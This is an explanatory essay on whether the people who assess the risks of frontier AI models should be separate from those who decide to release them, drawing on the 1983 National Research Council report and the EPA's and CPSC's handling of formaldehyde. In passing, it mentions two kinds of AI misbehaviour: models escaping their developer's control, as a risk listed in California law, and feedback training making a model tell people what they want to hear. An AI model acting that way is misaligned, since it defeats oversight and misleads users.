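# Separating risk assessment from risk-benefit decisions in frontier AI governance

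## What is the difference between assessing a risk and deciding to accept it?

A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, and how uncertain those estimates are. Accepting a risk means that someone with authority decides an AI model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk and releases it. Companies that build the most capable models usually have one group assess the risk and another person or body decide whether to release the model. Regulators, space agencies and banks have argued for decades about how separate these two jobs should be, and AI developers now face the same argument.

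A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any developer can build. Lawmakers need a definition that is easier to measure, so California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The harms at issue are large, but the thresholds for them vary widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *SB 53* sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An incident that killed 100 people could therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The law also lists the ways a model might contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear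 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Most leading developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. California now requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to have one. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or review. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers that use them. OpenAI has two thresholds, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model is at "High" if it could widen existing routes to severe harm and at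 "Critical" if it could open new ones. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, checks on users, and protection against theft of the model, but it does not by itself determine whether the model can be released. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is the residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a model is safe, gives an example. A developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, then adds a second kind of training to catch more of the requests that still get through. The feedback training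 also makes the model more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Someone must then decide whether to spend more effort on this side effect or accept it. Safety engineers call this person the risk owner, meaning the named person who must answer for the decision to accept a risk.

In 1983 a committee of the US National Academies separated risk assessment from risk management, by which it meant choosing what to do about a risk in light of costs, benefits and other options. Many people now use "risk management" for the whole process, including assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in dividing that process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Bengio and colleagues combine analysis and evaluation into a single step, which covers both finding out how large a risk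 is and judging whether it is tolerable. The narrower 1983 sense is useful for asking who assesses a risk and who decides what to do about it.

A risk-benefit decision is the part of risk management that involves judging whether a model's expected benefits justify its residual risk. It is easy to confuse with a threshold test. Under the standards that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk beforehand, compares the results of the analysis with them, and may release the product if it passes. Any weighing of benefits happens earlier, when someone chooses the criteria. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration does this by setting the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry. In a risk-benefit decision, benefits are weighed against risk separately for each model.

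AI developers combine fixed limits on risk with weighing risks against benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to stop work on any model whose risk is critical and cannot be mitigated. For models with less severe risks, the developer says it will consider risks and benefits together when deciding how to release them. Explicit numerical limits on risk are rare in these frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. These decisions therefore depend heavily on the judgment of whoever makes them.

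### Three degrees of separation

The mildest form of separation is a conceptual distinction, which keeps assessment and decision apart in reasoning and in writing, whoever performs them. A single engineer can make it by writing "the chance is about 1 in 10,000" on one page and "we think that is worth it, for these reasons" on the next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's risk reports to set out the risk left after safeguards and then explain, under a separate heading, whether the benefits justify it. The 1983 committee recommended a conceptual distinction for US regulators but advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation.

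Role separation goes further by giving the two jobs to different people within one organisation. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In both cases, the assessors and decision-makers still work for the same company, which has products to sell.

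With organisational separation, one organisation assesses the risk and another decides whether to accept it. An outside laboratory might produce the estimate and leave the choice to the company, or the company might produce the estimate and leave the choice to a regulator. Anthropic leans towards the second arrangement in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it writes that third parties would ideally determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

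A company can have role separation without a conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and accepting it. Suppose a safety team sends the executives a one-line finding, "safe to deploy". The roles are separate, since the team and the executives are different people. But "safe" already includes a judgment about how much danger is tolerable, and the executives cannot tell which harms the team considered or how likely it thought they were. Someone who wants to know how well a company separates the two jobs therefore has to read its documents as well as its organisation chart.

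### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. A company's assessors study a new model with its safeguards in place. They put the chance that it enables a catastrophe killing 10,000 people at 1 in 10,000 a year. They are unsure of this, and give a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

- low end: 1/100,000 × 10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year
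- central estimate: 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1 death a year
- high end: 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year

"One expected death a year" can mislead, because this catastrophe would kill nobody in nearly every year and 10,000 people if it happened. Over ten years, the central estimate amounts to about a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe, and the high estimate to about 1 in 100. The average may also differ from the central estimate. If the assessors thought all three estimates equally likely, the average would be 3.7 deaths a year, because the high estimate pulls it up. All of this is still part of assessing the risk, and good assessors would explain it.

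Real assessments are rarely this tidy. The section headings of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describe risks in words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", not in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. Made-up figures are still useful in an example because they show exactly where the calculation ends and the decision begins.

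A risk estimate doesn't settle whether to accept the risk. Suppose the model speeds up drug research enough to save 50 lives a year. Forecasters can estimate that figure much as they estimate the risk, but someone still has to decide which benefits count, such as the company's revenue or the convenience of people who use the model to write emails. Anthropic's policy calls for an analysis of the benefits of continuing when the company justifies going ahead partly on the ground that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. Those benefits include Anthropic's own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Some readers will think it self-serving to count that benefit and others will think it the most important one, and better data on the model's dangers wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

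The argument about other companies' models concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. If nine in ten of the imagined catastrophes would happen anyway with a rival's model, the marginal risk is 0.1 expected deaths a year instead of 1. Assessors can report both numbers, but someone else has to decide which one the company should be held responsible for.

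The benefits and the risks may also fall on different people. Patients, subscribers and shareholders receive the benefits, but the 10,000 dead could be anyone, including people who have never used the model or who live where the company does not sell it. Subtracting lives lost from lives saved means letting a cured patient cancel out a killed bystander, and many people would reject that even if they trusted every figure. The 1983 committee saw something similar in disputes over toxic chemicals, and attributed part of their bitterness to the unequal distribution of costs and benefits among different groups.

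Finally, the estimate covers only one plan, and the company has others. It could wait, add safeguards, or release the model only to users it has vetted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of the dice with fixed odds and argues that *how* to build it matters as well as *whether*. In the invented case, suppose that releasing the model only to vetted users would make the catastrophe ten times less likely at every point in the range and would save 45 lives a year instead of 50.

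| Plan | Lives saved a year | Expected deaths (central / high end) | Net lives saved (central / high end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 50 | 1 / 10 | 49 / 40 |
| Vetted users only | 45 | 0.1 / 1 | 44.9 / 44 |

Release to everyone is the better option on the central estimate, but restricted release is better at the high end of the range. Even when the assessors have done their work properly, the choice depends on how much weight to give the high end, which is a question about caution. The decision-maker also needed a second estimate, for a plan the assessors might never have considered unless somebody had asked. So even where different people do the two jobs, they have to talk to each other. The 1983 committee made the same point when it wrote that distinguishing assessment from management did not mean isolating one from the other.

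### Two claims about separation

People who favour separation claim that it stops the wish to deploy from shaping the risk estimate. The invented range, whose ends differ by a factor of a hundred, shows why this might matter. An executive with a launch date could settle near 1 in 100,000 without lying, by choosing the more favourable assumption at each doubtful step. Expected deaths would then be 0.1 a year, which would settle whether the benefits justify the risk before anyone had debated it. The wish to deploy is much less likely to influence the estimate if the assessors have no stake in the launch and finish their work before anyone tells them which answer would be welcome.

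The rival claim is that when two parties share the work, each can treat the decision as the other's. The assessors can say they supplied a number without recommending that anyone act on it, and the executives can say they followed the experts. Nobody has had to sign a statement such as "I judged that a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people was worth taking, and these are my reasons." Formal authority does not fully solve this, because a chief executive who has the power to decide may still describe each release as what the assessment supported.

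Both claims can be true of the same arrangement. The company could put its assessors in a protected team, and they could report a risk of 1 in 10,000 even though the leadership hoped for a lower number. The leadership could then note that the risk is "low" and release the model to everyone, without recording why one expected death a year was acceptable or why it passed over the restricted release. After a catastrophe, the assessors would blame the leadership, and the leadership would cite the report. Separation would have protected the estimate, as its supporters promised, but left nobody clearly responsible for the decision, as its critics feared. If a founder made both the estimate and the decision alone, everyone would know whom to blame, but nobody would have much reason to trust the estimate. Whether the estimate was sound and whether anyone took responsibility for the decision are therefore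 largely separate questions.

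## What did the 1983 National Research Council report recommend?

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) recommended a conceptual distinction between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them, but opposed assigning the two to separate organisations. Specialists often call the report the Red Book. It was produced by the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the government on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences.

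### Why Congress asked for it

During the 1970s Congress gave federal agencies new powers over chemicals in food, workplaces, air and water. Over the same period, laboratories learned to detect chemicals at lower concentrations, and animal tests identified more suspected causes of cancer. The evidence was seldom conclusive. According to the National Research Council, fewer than 30 substances had a definite link to cancer in humans, about 1,500 had reportedly caused it in animals, and scientists had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known chemicals. When an agency restricted a chemical on such evidence, companies could document their costs in detail, but nobody could identify the particular people the restriction protected.

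Disputes followed over one substance after another. Congress passed a special law to keep the sweetener saccharin on the market. People disputed regulators' decisions even on asbestos, whose harm to health the committee called clear. Critics blamed the risk assessments. They said agencies overstated the danger of chemicals they meant to restrict and understated the danger of those they meant to leave alone. They also said agencies could not keep good scientists and might reach different answers about the same chemical.

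Two proposals to take risk assessment away from regulators prompted the study. The American Industrial Health Council (AIHC), an industry group, published one in 1979. Representative William Wampler introduced the other in 1980, and it became H.R. 638. Both would have set up a national panel of scientists, but the two panels would have had different powers.

| | H.R. 638 | AIHC proposal |
|---|---|---|
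| Members | 15, full-time | 15, part-time, under the National Academy of Sciences |
| Scope | Formal adjudications only | Any agency proceeding that turned on a risk assessment |
| Force of the panel's findings | Binding on the agency | Presumed valid, but open to rebuttal |
| Deadline | 90 days | None |

According to the report's summary, Congress asked the committee to assess the merits of separating the analysis of risks from making regulatory policy, and to consider whether a single organisation could assess risks for all the agencies and whether the agencies could share uniform guidelines. The committee worked from October 1981 to January 1983, and its members included people from universities, chemical and consulting companies, a conservation group and the United Auto Workers union.

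### Formaldehyde, step by step

The committee, which was concerned with harm to health from environmental hazards, divided risk assessment into four steps that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still uses in its guidance. The case of formaldehyde, which *The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Risk Assessment for Formaldehyde* follows in detail, shows how the steps fit together. Stigliani wrote this study for the committee as one of a set of working papers (Stigliani, St. Hilaire and colleagues, 1983), and its judgments are his own.

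Builders used to insulate houses by pumping urea-formaldehyde foam into the walls, and unreacted formaldehyde could escape into the rooms as gas. In 1976 the Denver district attorney's consumer office petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, for a standard on home insulation. More than 2,000 people complained to the commission about symptoms they attributed to the foam.

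The first step, hazard identification, is to determine whether a chemical can cause the harm at all. In October 1979 a trade association told the commission that rats breathing 15 parts per million (ppm) of formaldehyde had developed cancer of the nose in a study by the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology (CIIT). A panel of sixteen government scientists reviewed the study. A virus had infected the animals partway through, and the gas had badly irritated their noses, but the panel thought it unlikely that either accounted for the tumours. Hamsters apparently did not develop them. Studies of industrial workers and morticians were too weak to settle the matter. The panel concluded that it was "prudent to regard formaldehyde as posing a carcinogenic risk to humans", and calling this "prudent" already involved some policy judgement.

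Dose-response assessment, the second step, estimates how the risk changes with the dose. The lowest dose of formaldehyde the rats had breathed was about 2 ppm, and people in insulated houses generally breathed much less, so the commission had to estimate the risk at doses below those tested. It used two curves. The first was the upper 95% confidence limit of a model that assumed that, at low doses, risk is proportional to dose, so only a zero dose carries no risk. The second was the best fit to the data, and it gave a risk of essentially zero at low doses. The commission also assumed that a given concentration was as dangerous to a person as to a rat if both breathed it for the same share of their lives.

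Exposure assessment then measures or estimates how much of the chemical people are exposed to. The commission had 1,164 readings from houses with the foam and subtracted a background level calculated from 103 readings in houses without it. Levels did not differ significantly between houses whose residents had complained and those whose residents had not.

The last step, risk characterisation, combines exposure with dose-response to estimate how many people the chemical might harm and how uncertain that figure is. Using the cautious curve, Stigliani puts the added lifetime risk at up to 50 deaths in a million in one place and 60 to 90 cancers in a million in another. With the best-fitting curve, the same data on rats and houses implied almost no risk.

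The commission still had to choose a regulatory response. That choice was risk management, which draws on political, social, economic and engineering information as well as the risk estimate. The committee said that risk management requires value judgments about how much risk is acceptable and what costs of control are reasonable. Under its statute, the commission had to decide whether the foam presented an unreasonable risk and whether any feasible standard, including a warning label, would adequately protect the public. In June 1980, when it was considering only irritation and allergy, it had proposed requiring manufacturers to warn buyers. In April 1982, after it had the cancer estimate, it banned the foam from homes and schools.

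The ban took effect on 10 August 1982 and ended on 24 August 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). Industry petitioners had challenged it in the Fifth Circuit, which overturned it in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). CPSC (1983) announced that it still considered the foam hazardous and would keep monitoring sales and complaints.

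### Policy inside the assessment

The two curves are an example of what the committee called inference options, the scientifically plausible ways of bridging a gap in the evidence. The National Research Council's *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the report's first chapter, lists 25 points in hazard identification where an assessor has to choose among such options, and 13 more in dose-response assessment. The assessor has to decide, for example, whether a benign tumour counts the same as a malignant one, whether a positive result in rats outweighs a negative one in hamsters, and how to convert a rat's dose into a human one. The last choice alone could change an estimate by a factor of up to 35.

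More experiments would settle some of these questions but not all. The largest animal study on record had used 24,000 animals, and its designers had aimed only to find the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%. Regulators often worried about smaller risks, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. At those levels the assessor depends on a model, and models that fit the observed data about equally well can give very different estimates. For one cancer-causing nitrosamine, an earlier Research Council study had calculated the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two models gave doses of 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, while a third gave 2.7, about ninety times the lowest figure.

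An assessor who faces such a choice may pick the more cautious model because overestimating a danger seems better than underestimating it. The committee called these choices risk assessment policy. They are policy because they can't be settled by science alone, but they belong to the assessment because nobody can finish an estimate without making them. Risk management policy, by contrast, concerns the costs, benefits and politics of acting on a particular substance. A rule that assessors will count benign tumours for every chemical is risk assessment policy. If assessors stopped counting them for formaldehyde because builders liked the foam, risk management concerns would be influencing the estimate. The committee thought that even the appearance of this would undermine an assessment's credibility.

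In practice people found the line hard to see, as the formaldehyde case again shows. Stigliani notes that the CPSC strongly preferred the cautious curve and defended it on purely scientific grounds, as the more biologically plausible of the two. If the commission also wanted to err on the side of safety, it never wrote that down. One critic, CIIT's research director James Gibson, argued that mucus in the nose carries off small amounts of formaldehyde before it reaches the cells, which would make low doses much safer than the cautious curve implied. The commission pointed to benign tumours in rats at 2 ppm and to irritation at levels as low as 0.25 ppm. Better data could in principle have resolved that part of the dispute, which was about biology, but not the question of how cautious to be in the meantime.

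The EPA reviewed much the same evidence and reached the opposite decision. In spring 1981 its staff drafted a notice giving formaldehyde priority, but the newly appointed administrator, Anne Gorsuch, did not sign it. In February 1982 John Todhunter, one of her assistant administrators, recommended against priority treatment, partly by disputing the staff's assessment. Two rats exposed to 5.6 ppm had developed malignant tumours, while none of the unexposed rats had. The staff counted this as an effect, but Todhunter cited CIIT's finding that the difference was not statistically significant. He also argued that the staff's figures, even if correct, were too low to justify fast action. This second argument was about risk management, and he could have made it while accepting the staff's assessment.

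To address hidden choices, the committee recommended written inference guidelines that would set, in advance, the default option for assessors to use when data were insufficient. Assessors could depart from a default if they gave scientific reasons. An outside board of experts would draft the guidelines, and agencies would then choose among the options that science left open, because the committee thought elected or appointed officials should make that choice. Some members wanted the experts to name the option they found best supported even where scientists were divided, but others thought this would let scientists set policy while calling it science.

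Guidelines would not remove politics from risk assessment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace standards, had adopted a policy on assessing carcinogens in 1980 that reflected the outlook of its senior officials, and by 1983 their successors were planning to change it. But a general rule is at least visible, and an official who wants a lower risk estimate for one chemical has to explain why the rule doesn't apply. Philosophers have since argued over whether assessors could leave such value judgments entirely to someone else.

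### How four agencies divided the work

The committee also wanted to know whether agencies that separated the two jobs produced better assessments. The report's third chapter, "Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment," compares how the four agencies that regulated most chemical risks organized the work.

OSHA came closest to organisational separation. When Congress created the agency in 1970, it placed the health experts in a separate body, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in another government department, hoping they would be less exposed to political influence there. NIOSH was to evaluate hazards and recommend standards, and OSHA was to issue them. But NIOSH largely chose its own subjects, and relatively few of its documents led to standards, which the committee attributed to the difficulty of coordinating bodies in different departments. OSHA eventually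 hired its own health scientists and did its own assessments. The committee could not tell whether the separation had kept economic considerations out of NIOSH's work, partly because NIOSH had no written guidelines to check the work against. Within OSHA, managers tried to have one office assess carcinogens and another draft the standards, but they had so few staff that the same people ended up doing both.

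The EPA had role separation but still blurred the conceptual distinction between science and policy. Its Carcinogen Assessment Group was in the research office, away from the daily pressures of the offices that wrote regulations, and from 1976 it assessed about 150 chemicals with a small and very stable staff. The EPA office that regulated toxic substances did not use the group, apparently in part because it took too long. More seriously, the group kept changing its guidelines without writing down the current version. One panel of outside reviewers objected to conclusions it thought were scientific but EPA staff regarded as cautious policy.

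At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), scientists and regulators worked together in the Bureau of Foods. An internal committee of twelve employees decided which substances caused cancer, usually without writing a formal assessment that outsiders could examine. In 1979 the FDA announced that it was considering action against nitrite, a food preservative, before the bureau's scientists could evaluate the crucial data. The National Research Council committee noted that people often cited this episode as a reason for regular outside review.

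The FDA had also tried referring questions to outsiders, with mixed results. It once had a board of three independent scientists hear the dispute over the sweetener aspartame. This took more than a year, and the FDA's commissioner rejected the board's conclusion that the agency should not approve the product. The FDA's panels on over-the-counter medicines did much better. Seventeen panels held 522 meetings over nine years and evaluated 722 active ingredients. They worked in public and gave full written reasons, and manufacturers accepted nearly all their judgments on safety. The committee attributed this partly to the openness and documentation. It also noted that the reviews moved slowly enough for companies to adapt and had rarely threatened a major product.

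The CPSC was the smallest of the four agencies. Its health scientists did the assessments, and five politically appointed commissioners decided by majority vote. In the formaldehyde case, Stigliani found no apparent contact between the two groups while the scientists worked on the cancer estimate. The panel of sixteen government scientists was meant to inform all four agencies, but only the CPSC issued a ban. The committee did not consider this a failure, because the agencies dealt with different exposures under different laws, and it saw no reason for a shared assessment to lead them all to the same decision.

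### Why the committee opposed a separate organisation

The committee used "organizational separation" to mean anything from a separate office to a separate institution. It rejected only a separate institution, which it judged "not appropriate". It left each agency to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of putting its assessors in their own office and decide for itself.

The National Research Council committee opposed a separate institution for risk assessment mainly because it thought the biggest problem was how little anyone knew about the hazards, and a new institution would have to work from the same rat studies. It also expected a separate institution to respond more slowly to regulators' needs and to set its own priorities, as NIOSH had.

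Complete isolation would also make it harder for assessors and regulators to exchange the information they need. An assessor estimating future exposure has to know which controls the regulator is considering, and new options tend to come up during the work. The regulator needs to hear from the assessor, in person if possible, how good the evidence is and which assumptions the assessment depends on.

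Risk assessment policy gives a further reason against moving assessment out of the agencies. If an assessment contains policy choices, those choices move with it, so the move would not achieve the separation of science from policy that the supporters of H.R. 638 and the AIHC panel hoped for. The new organisation would be deciding how cautious the government should be, and would have to answer politically for that, as the agencies already did.

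Finally, the committee found no clear advantage for any one structure. This is the weakest of its reasons. The committee acknowledged that it had no accepted criteria for judging an agency's assessments, little hard data, and only a handful of agencies to compare, which differed in their laws, staffs and histories. It said any prediction about reorganisation was unavoidably a matter of judgment, and that separation might help keep management considerations out of an assessment. The survey therefore leaves open whether separation protects assessors. The committee could not detect such protection in the cases it had, while the delays and poor coordination were plain enough in some of them.

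### What it recommended instead

The committee thought that other measures could protect the distinction with fewer drawbacks. The first was a detailed written assessment, which the agency would finish before deciding whether to regulate and would make public. In it, the assessors would state which inference options they had used and why, and acknowledge gaps in the data. Having to explain each step makes it harder for an agency to let a preferred outcome influence the assessment unnoticed. The committee also wanted written assessments for important decisions *not* to regulate. The CPSC only partly met this standard for formaldehyde. It had the panel's finding on cancer before it proposed the ban in February 1981, but did not complete its numerical estimate until that October.

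An independent panel of scientists would then review the assessment before the agency announced what it intended to do, because the committee had noticed that agencies were less open to criticism afterwards. The reviewers could not be agency employees, and they could not take part if they or their employers had a significant interest in the substance or had taken a public position on it. Their verdict would be public but would not bind the agency, because the committee held that whoever made a decision had to keep the authority for it and the duty to state its basis. The committee suggested that much of the benefit would come from assessors taking more care because they knew their work would be reviewed.

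Outside criticism can improve a risk estimate, as it did for formaldehyde. The CPSC had no standing panel, but it asked outside experts to comment. Kenny Crump, a consultant who served on the Research Council's committee and whose model the commission was using, pointed out a more accurate way to draw the curve at low doses, which lowered the estimated risk by a factor of 2.4. Industry critics complained that the reviewers all shared the commission's preference for cautious models, and Stigliani thought that an independent panel might have helped.

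The third measure was the uniform guidelines already described. The committee asked Congress to create a permanent Board on Risk Assessment Methods to draft them and keep them current. The board would study methods and how well the guidelines worked, but it would not assess individual chemicals or settle disputes about them. Its members could therefore debate a topic such as benign tumours without knowing whose product the answer would hurt. The committee concluded that the best place for the board was the National Research Council, the committee's parent body. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, stated in his covering letter that the idea was the committee's alone.

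### How far the report applies to AI developers

The report supports several things that some AI developers do. For instance, the separate headings in Anthropic's risk reports come close to the committee's first recommendation. The report also supports completing a written assessment before the decision, asking outsiders to criticise the assessment, and leaving the final authority with the person who has to decide. It supports regular conversation between assessors and decision-makers too, which a company might otherwise avoid for fear of seeming to pressure its safety team.

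The report gives much less support for separating the roles of assessor and decision-maker than its reputation suggests. The committee did not require a separate team of assessors, though it did not object to one, and its example of such a team, at the EPA, had the same confusion that separation was supposed to prevent. The report also draws the line between risk assessment and risk management in a different place from some companies. OpenAI's safety leaders, for example, review a model's safeguards and then recommend what to do. By the report's definitions, the review is risk assessment, but advice to release the model would be risk management, even though the company's leadership makes the decision.

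The committee's task did not cover other questions that matter to AI developers, such as how a company should protect an employee who reports an unwelcome risk or which executive should sign off on a release. The committee also did not say how large a benefit must be to justify a given risk, because Congress had not asked it to examine broad questions of social policy.

The analogy is weakest where the committee's reasons assume a regulator that judges other people's products, as the four agencies did. When a manufacturer wanted to sell a new food additive, it supplied the safety data, and the FDA's scientists evaluated them and decided whether the additive was safe. An AI developer fills both roles. It builds the model, runs many of the tests, writes the assessment and approves the release. Critics in 1983 worried that an agency might exaggerate or play down a risk to suit a policy it favoured.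 A developer has a more direct reason to play down a risk, because it collects the revenue from the model. Under the committee's rule on conflicts of interest, none of a developer's employees could sit on the panel that reviewed its model.

Some of the arguments against organisational separation also apply to AI. Moving AI assessors to an outside body would not by itself produce better tests of what a model can do, and outsiders might struggle to get the information they needed. The CPSC had that trouble with formaldehyde. CIIT withheld its data on benign tumours and on how quickly tumours appeared until it published its own final report, after the commission had finished its estimate. Stigliani writes that both would have raised the estimate. CIIT explained that it released data to everyone at once or not at all.

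The committee's argument from political accountability applies less well to AI companies. The committee saw little point in moving policy choices from agencies that already answered to Congress and the courts to a new body that would have to be made accountable too. The agencies had to publish proposed rules and take comments on them, and a court could strike down the final rule, as one did with the formaldehyde ban. A company's choice about how cautious to be when its tests are inconclusive does not go through that process. Giving that choice to an outside assessor might therefore increase public accountability, provided that the assessor answered to someone other than the company. The committee never had to weigh that possibility, because the assessors whose work it considered moving were all public servants.

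## What happened when regulators put the distinction into practice?

American regulators kept assessors and decision-makers further apart than the 1983 committee had advised, and later committees spent years trying to bring them back into contact. The European Union went further and gave the two jobs to different organisations. This protected its assessors' position, but the governments that were meant to help decide could not agree on some of the most disputed products.

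### Ruckelshaus at the EPA

William Ruckelshaus was the EPA's first administrator, from 1970 to 1973. President Reagan brought him back in May 1983 to replace Anne Gorsuch, whose officials had disputed their own staff's assessment of formaldehyde. By then, Goldstein writes in *Risk Assessment and the Interface Between Science and Law*, public confidence in the EPA had eroded because people thought it used science for political ends.

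On 22 June, Ruckelshaus told the National Academy of Sciences that assessments at the EPA had to rest only on scientific evidence and scientific consensus. He said nothing would damage public confidence faster than a suspicion that policy had influenced them. The committee had asked for a conceptual distinction and had left each agency to decide whether its assessors needed their own office. But in the speech, printed in EPA Journal's *Charting a New Course* (1983), Ruckelshaus said the committee wanted the two functions "separated as much as possible within a regulatory agency", and that the EPA now did this. Others would repeat this misreading.

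Eight months later, Ruckelshaus was less sure that separation would work. In *Risk in a Free Society*, a speech at Princeton, he said he had found it "rather more difficult to accomplish in practice" (Ruckelshaus, 1984). He still defended the reason for it. Many statutes forced the EPA to act once science had established a risk, and if the required action would do great economic damage, the person in charge would be tempted to ask for a new interpretation of the data. He compared risk data to a captured spy, who will say anything under enough torture.

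The distinction was difficult to apply partly because assessors have values too. Ruckelshaus cited an Academy report that estimated between 0.22 and 1,144,000 expected bladder cancers over 70 years among people who consumed 120 milligrams of saccharin a day. That range is too wide to base a decision on, so scientists narrow it, and their training affects how they do so. An oncologist who cares about the differences between types of lesion may dismiss a test result that a public health epidemiologist takes seriously.

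Ruckelshaus also found that he could not do his own job without questioning the assessors about theirs, which he called "a real quandary". EPA scientists usually made cautious assumptions and reported a plausible upper limit on the risk. That works well when the limit is tiny, because nobody then needs to worry. When it is large, the administrator has to know how likely real damage is with no controls, partial controls and full controls. To find out, he has to ask which cautious assumptions the scientists combined, and this involves the policymaker in the assessment again.

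Ruckelshaus considered giving the assessments to a panel of eminent outsiders but rejected the idea, because experts disagree and a panel would produce "dissenting advocacy" instead of a trusted answer. He preferred to publish ranges and assumptions and let people argue about them. The EPA tried this in Tacoma, Washington, where a copper smelter with about 600 workers emitted arsenic. Even the best available controls would have left a cancer risk that residents might not accept, and reducing it further might have meant closing the plant. The agency held three workshops in addition to the legally required public hearing. Some people concluded that Ruckelshaus was abdicating, or that the town would vote on whether it wanted jobs or health. He replied that the decision was entirely his, and that he wanted to hear residents' views but would not be bound by them. Consultation can therefore make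 it unclear who is responsible for a decision, although in this case a plain public statement corrected the impression.

By the end of 1984 the EPA had proposed five sets of assessment guidelines, covering cancer, mutations, developmental harm, chemical mixtures and exposure. It had also set up a forum of senior scientists to resolve disputes between assessors. In an interview in EPA Journal's *Protecting Public Health* (1984), Ruckelshaus admitted that this had limits. Scientists had sat in his office "poles apart" on the risk of a particular substance, and he then had to make a judgment, so the decision-maker was still settling the assessment.

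### Complaints that separation had gone too far

Warner North, who served on the 1983 committee, later told a National Academies workshop that health agencies had arguably gone too far in separating the two jobs. He also thought assessors relied too heavily on simple procedures. These were good enough for screening many chemicals, but agencies also used them for major regulations, where a closer scientific argument might have justified a different estimate.

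Sedman and Hadley (1992), in *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, questioned whether the two jobs should always be separate. They noted that a physician both diagnoses and treats, and that few patients would want treatment from someone who didn't understand their condition. They also pointed to garages, opened about twenty years earlier, that diagnosed car trouble but did no repairs and so had no reason to invent faults. By 1992 the Sacramento yellow pages listed essentially none. Sedman and Hadley conceded that a physician who profits from a treatment may recommend too much of it.

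These analogies are imperfect because a patient can refuse treatment and a motorist can try another garage, but people who live beside a waste site have no such choice. The article's account of how separation goes wrong is more useful. Sedman and Hadley suggested that a manager who took no part in the assessment will concentrate on things he does understand, such as meetings, public relations and mission statements, and lose sight of the risk itself.

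### Four attempts at repair

The EPA's difficulty regulating toxic air pollutants shows why Congress kept asking for advice. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to protect public health from these pollutants with an "ample margin of safety", which seemed to mean zero emissions, whatever the cost, for a carcinogen with no safe dose. The EPA responded by listing only eight pollutants in 20 years.

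In 1987 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to work in two steps. The agency first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and only then could it consider technical feasibility in choosing the margin of safety. The EPA settled on a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 as presumptively acceptable for the most exposed person, and aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. The first step excluded feasibility, but it was not risk assessment in the 1983 sense, because no experiment could show that a risk of 1 in 10,000 was acceptable.

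In 1990, Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act's rules for hazardous pollutants. It listed 189 of them and required controls based on the best technology in use, so the EPA no longer had to estimate each risk before acting. Once the controls were in place, the EPA would assess the remaining risk and decide whether to go further.

The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which recounts this history, dealt mainly with judgments hidden in assessments. In 1986 the EPA had adopted guidelines with default assumptions for cancer, and it was the only federal agency to do so. The 1994 committee accepted that assessors need defaults. It asked which defaults suited which task, and how much evidence should persuade an assessor to abandon one. It also thought the four-step model was too fragmented, so it organised much of its report around problems that cut across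 the steps, such as uncertainty and differences in people's susceptibility. In 2009 another committee found that the EPA, for the most part, still had no clear general guidance on how much evidence should be needed to abandon a default.

In 1996 a new National Academies committee examined a different failure, in which scientists carefully answered the wrong question. Its report, *Understanding Risk*, describes the EPA's reassessment of dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste. The reassessment cost $6 million, ran to 2,000 pages and drew on an estimated $1 billion of research, but it did not settle how dangerous low doses were. Even a firm answer would have given officials only part of what they needed. Someone deciding whether to allow an incinerator also has to consider many other chemicals, and illnesses besides cancer. The neighbours may care most about whether it is fair to put another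 polluting plant in a town that already has several.

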